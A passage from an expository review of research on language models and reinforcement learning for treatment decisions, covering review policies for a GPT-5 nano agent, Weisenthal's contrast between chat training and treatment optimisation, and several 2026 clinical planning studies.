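The team then checked the estimated gains for GPT-5 nano by running nine review policies directly, 456 times each. The randomised runs and the direct runs both gave positive gains for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped every time. For eight policies, the direct estimate lay inside the interval from the randomised runs. This is better evidence than any of the sepsis policies had, because the team actually ran the policies. However, the success rate over 456 runs has a standard error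 of up to 2.3 percentage points, so the check could miss moderate errors in the estimated gains. The intervals may also be too narrow for new tasks, because they treat all runs as independent even though the same 228 tasks appear many times.

A second experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which the agent manages contacts, messages and reminders. Its scoring gives partial credit. Across all calls to time and calculation tools, a review raised GPT-5 nano's score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that turns a date into a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the study reports results for 49 groups of calls, and about two of 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect, so Sawarni and colleagues recommend a separate trial for any tool that looks promising. The outcomes also leave out the cost of the reviews,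 which an operator would have to subtract, as Kitagawa and Tetenov subtracted the cost of job training.

### Why a good answer is not yet a good treatment

The customers in these experiments are software, so the researchers could restart the same task as often as they liked. A patient cannot restart her illness, and her outcome may take years to appear. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), Weisenthal argues that a chatbot is also trained for a different reward. The treatment problem is to choose the treatment with the best expected result for the patient, taking into account side effects and her wishes. The chat problem is to write a reply that resembles human text and satisfies the user. Both have the form of a reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference, but solving one does not solve the other.

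Weisenthal uses the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A chatbot trained on ratings from people who favour lifestyle changes will tend to recommend diet and exercise. Its advice may also change with who is asking. Neither the raters' preferences nor who is asking affects how likely a statin is to prevent a given patient's heart attack.

Training on doctors' notes would not fix this. A model that imitates notes learns which plan doctors usually write for a similar patient. If doctors prescribe statins based on cholesterol alone, the model will too, regardless of how many patients later have heart attacks, because its training objective doesn't include outcomes. Its fluent medical language can make this omission hard to notice. Weisenthal suggests adding a reward taken from later notes, such as whether the patient had a heart attack within ten years. Researchers would still have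 to either randomise patients or assume that the records contain every confounder.

The argument is about what a model is trained to do, and the resulting advice may still be good. Where trials have settled a question and doctors follow the results, a model that imitates those doctors passes the results on. Imitation can even be safer than optimising an outcome from confounded records, since several of the learned sepsis policies looked good only because of how researchers evaluated them.

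*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) turned patient records into an exercise in which a model must request information before it recommends a treatment. The reward depends on grades for the information the model gathers, its choice of treatment and its reasoning. After training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored higher overall than GPT-5.2 and had learned to request information more selectively. The grades measure the quality of the planning, so a high score does not show that patients would live longer.

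*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) rewards a liver cancer model for its intermediate findings, treatment rankings and survival estimates. This brings outcomes into training, but predicting how long patients lived after the treatment they received is different from estimating how long they would have lived after another, as in the vitamin and meditation app examples. R-LLMC comes closer to the second task because it estimates the long-term value of each candidate dose, though its evidence has the same weaknesses as the other sepsis studies.

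Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, were motivated by treatment regimes but worked with artificial problems. They fine-tuned a language model on sequences of decisions labelled with the best action. The model then read a few examples from a new problem and had to choose actions in it without further training. In Markov decision processes with long horizons, the fine-tuned model's shortfall from the best possible reward was roughly half that of the original model given the same examples. Fine-tuning also helped when the state was partly hidden or when several models of the problem were plausible.

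Zhang and colleagues also explain in theory how a simplified version of such a model could work. One layer of the network can fit the Q-function to the examples in its input by something close to least-squares regression. The theory assumes that every example comes with the correct optimal Q-value. In the experiments, the examples came with the best actions, which the researchers could compute because they had built the problems themselves. They suggest that models or experts could provide these labels in medicine. For most diseases, however, someone would have to estimate the optimal regime from trials or records before a language model could learn to imitate it.
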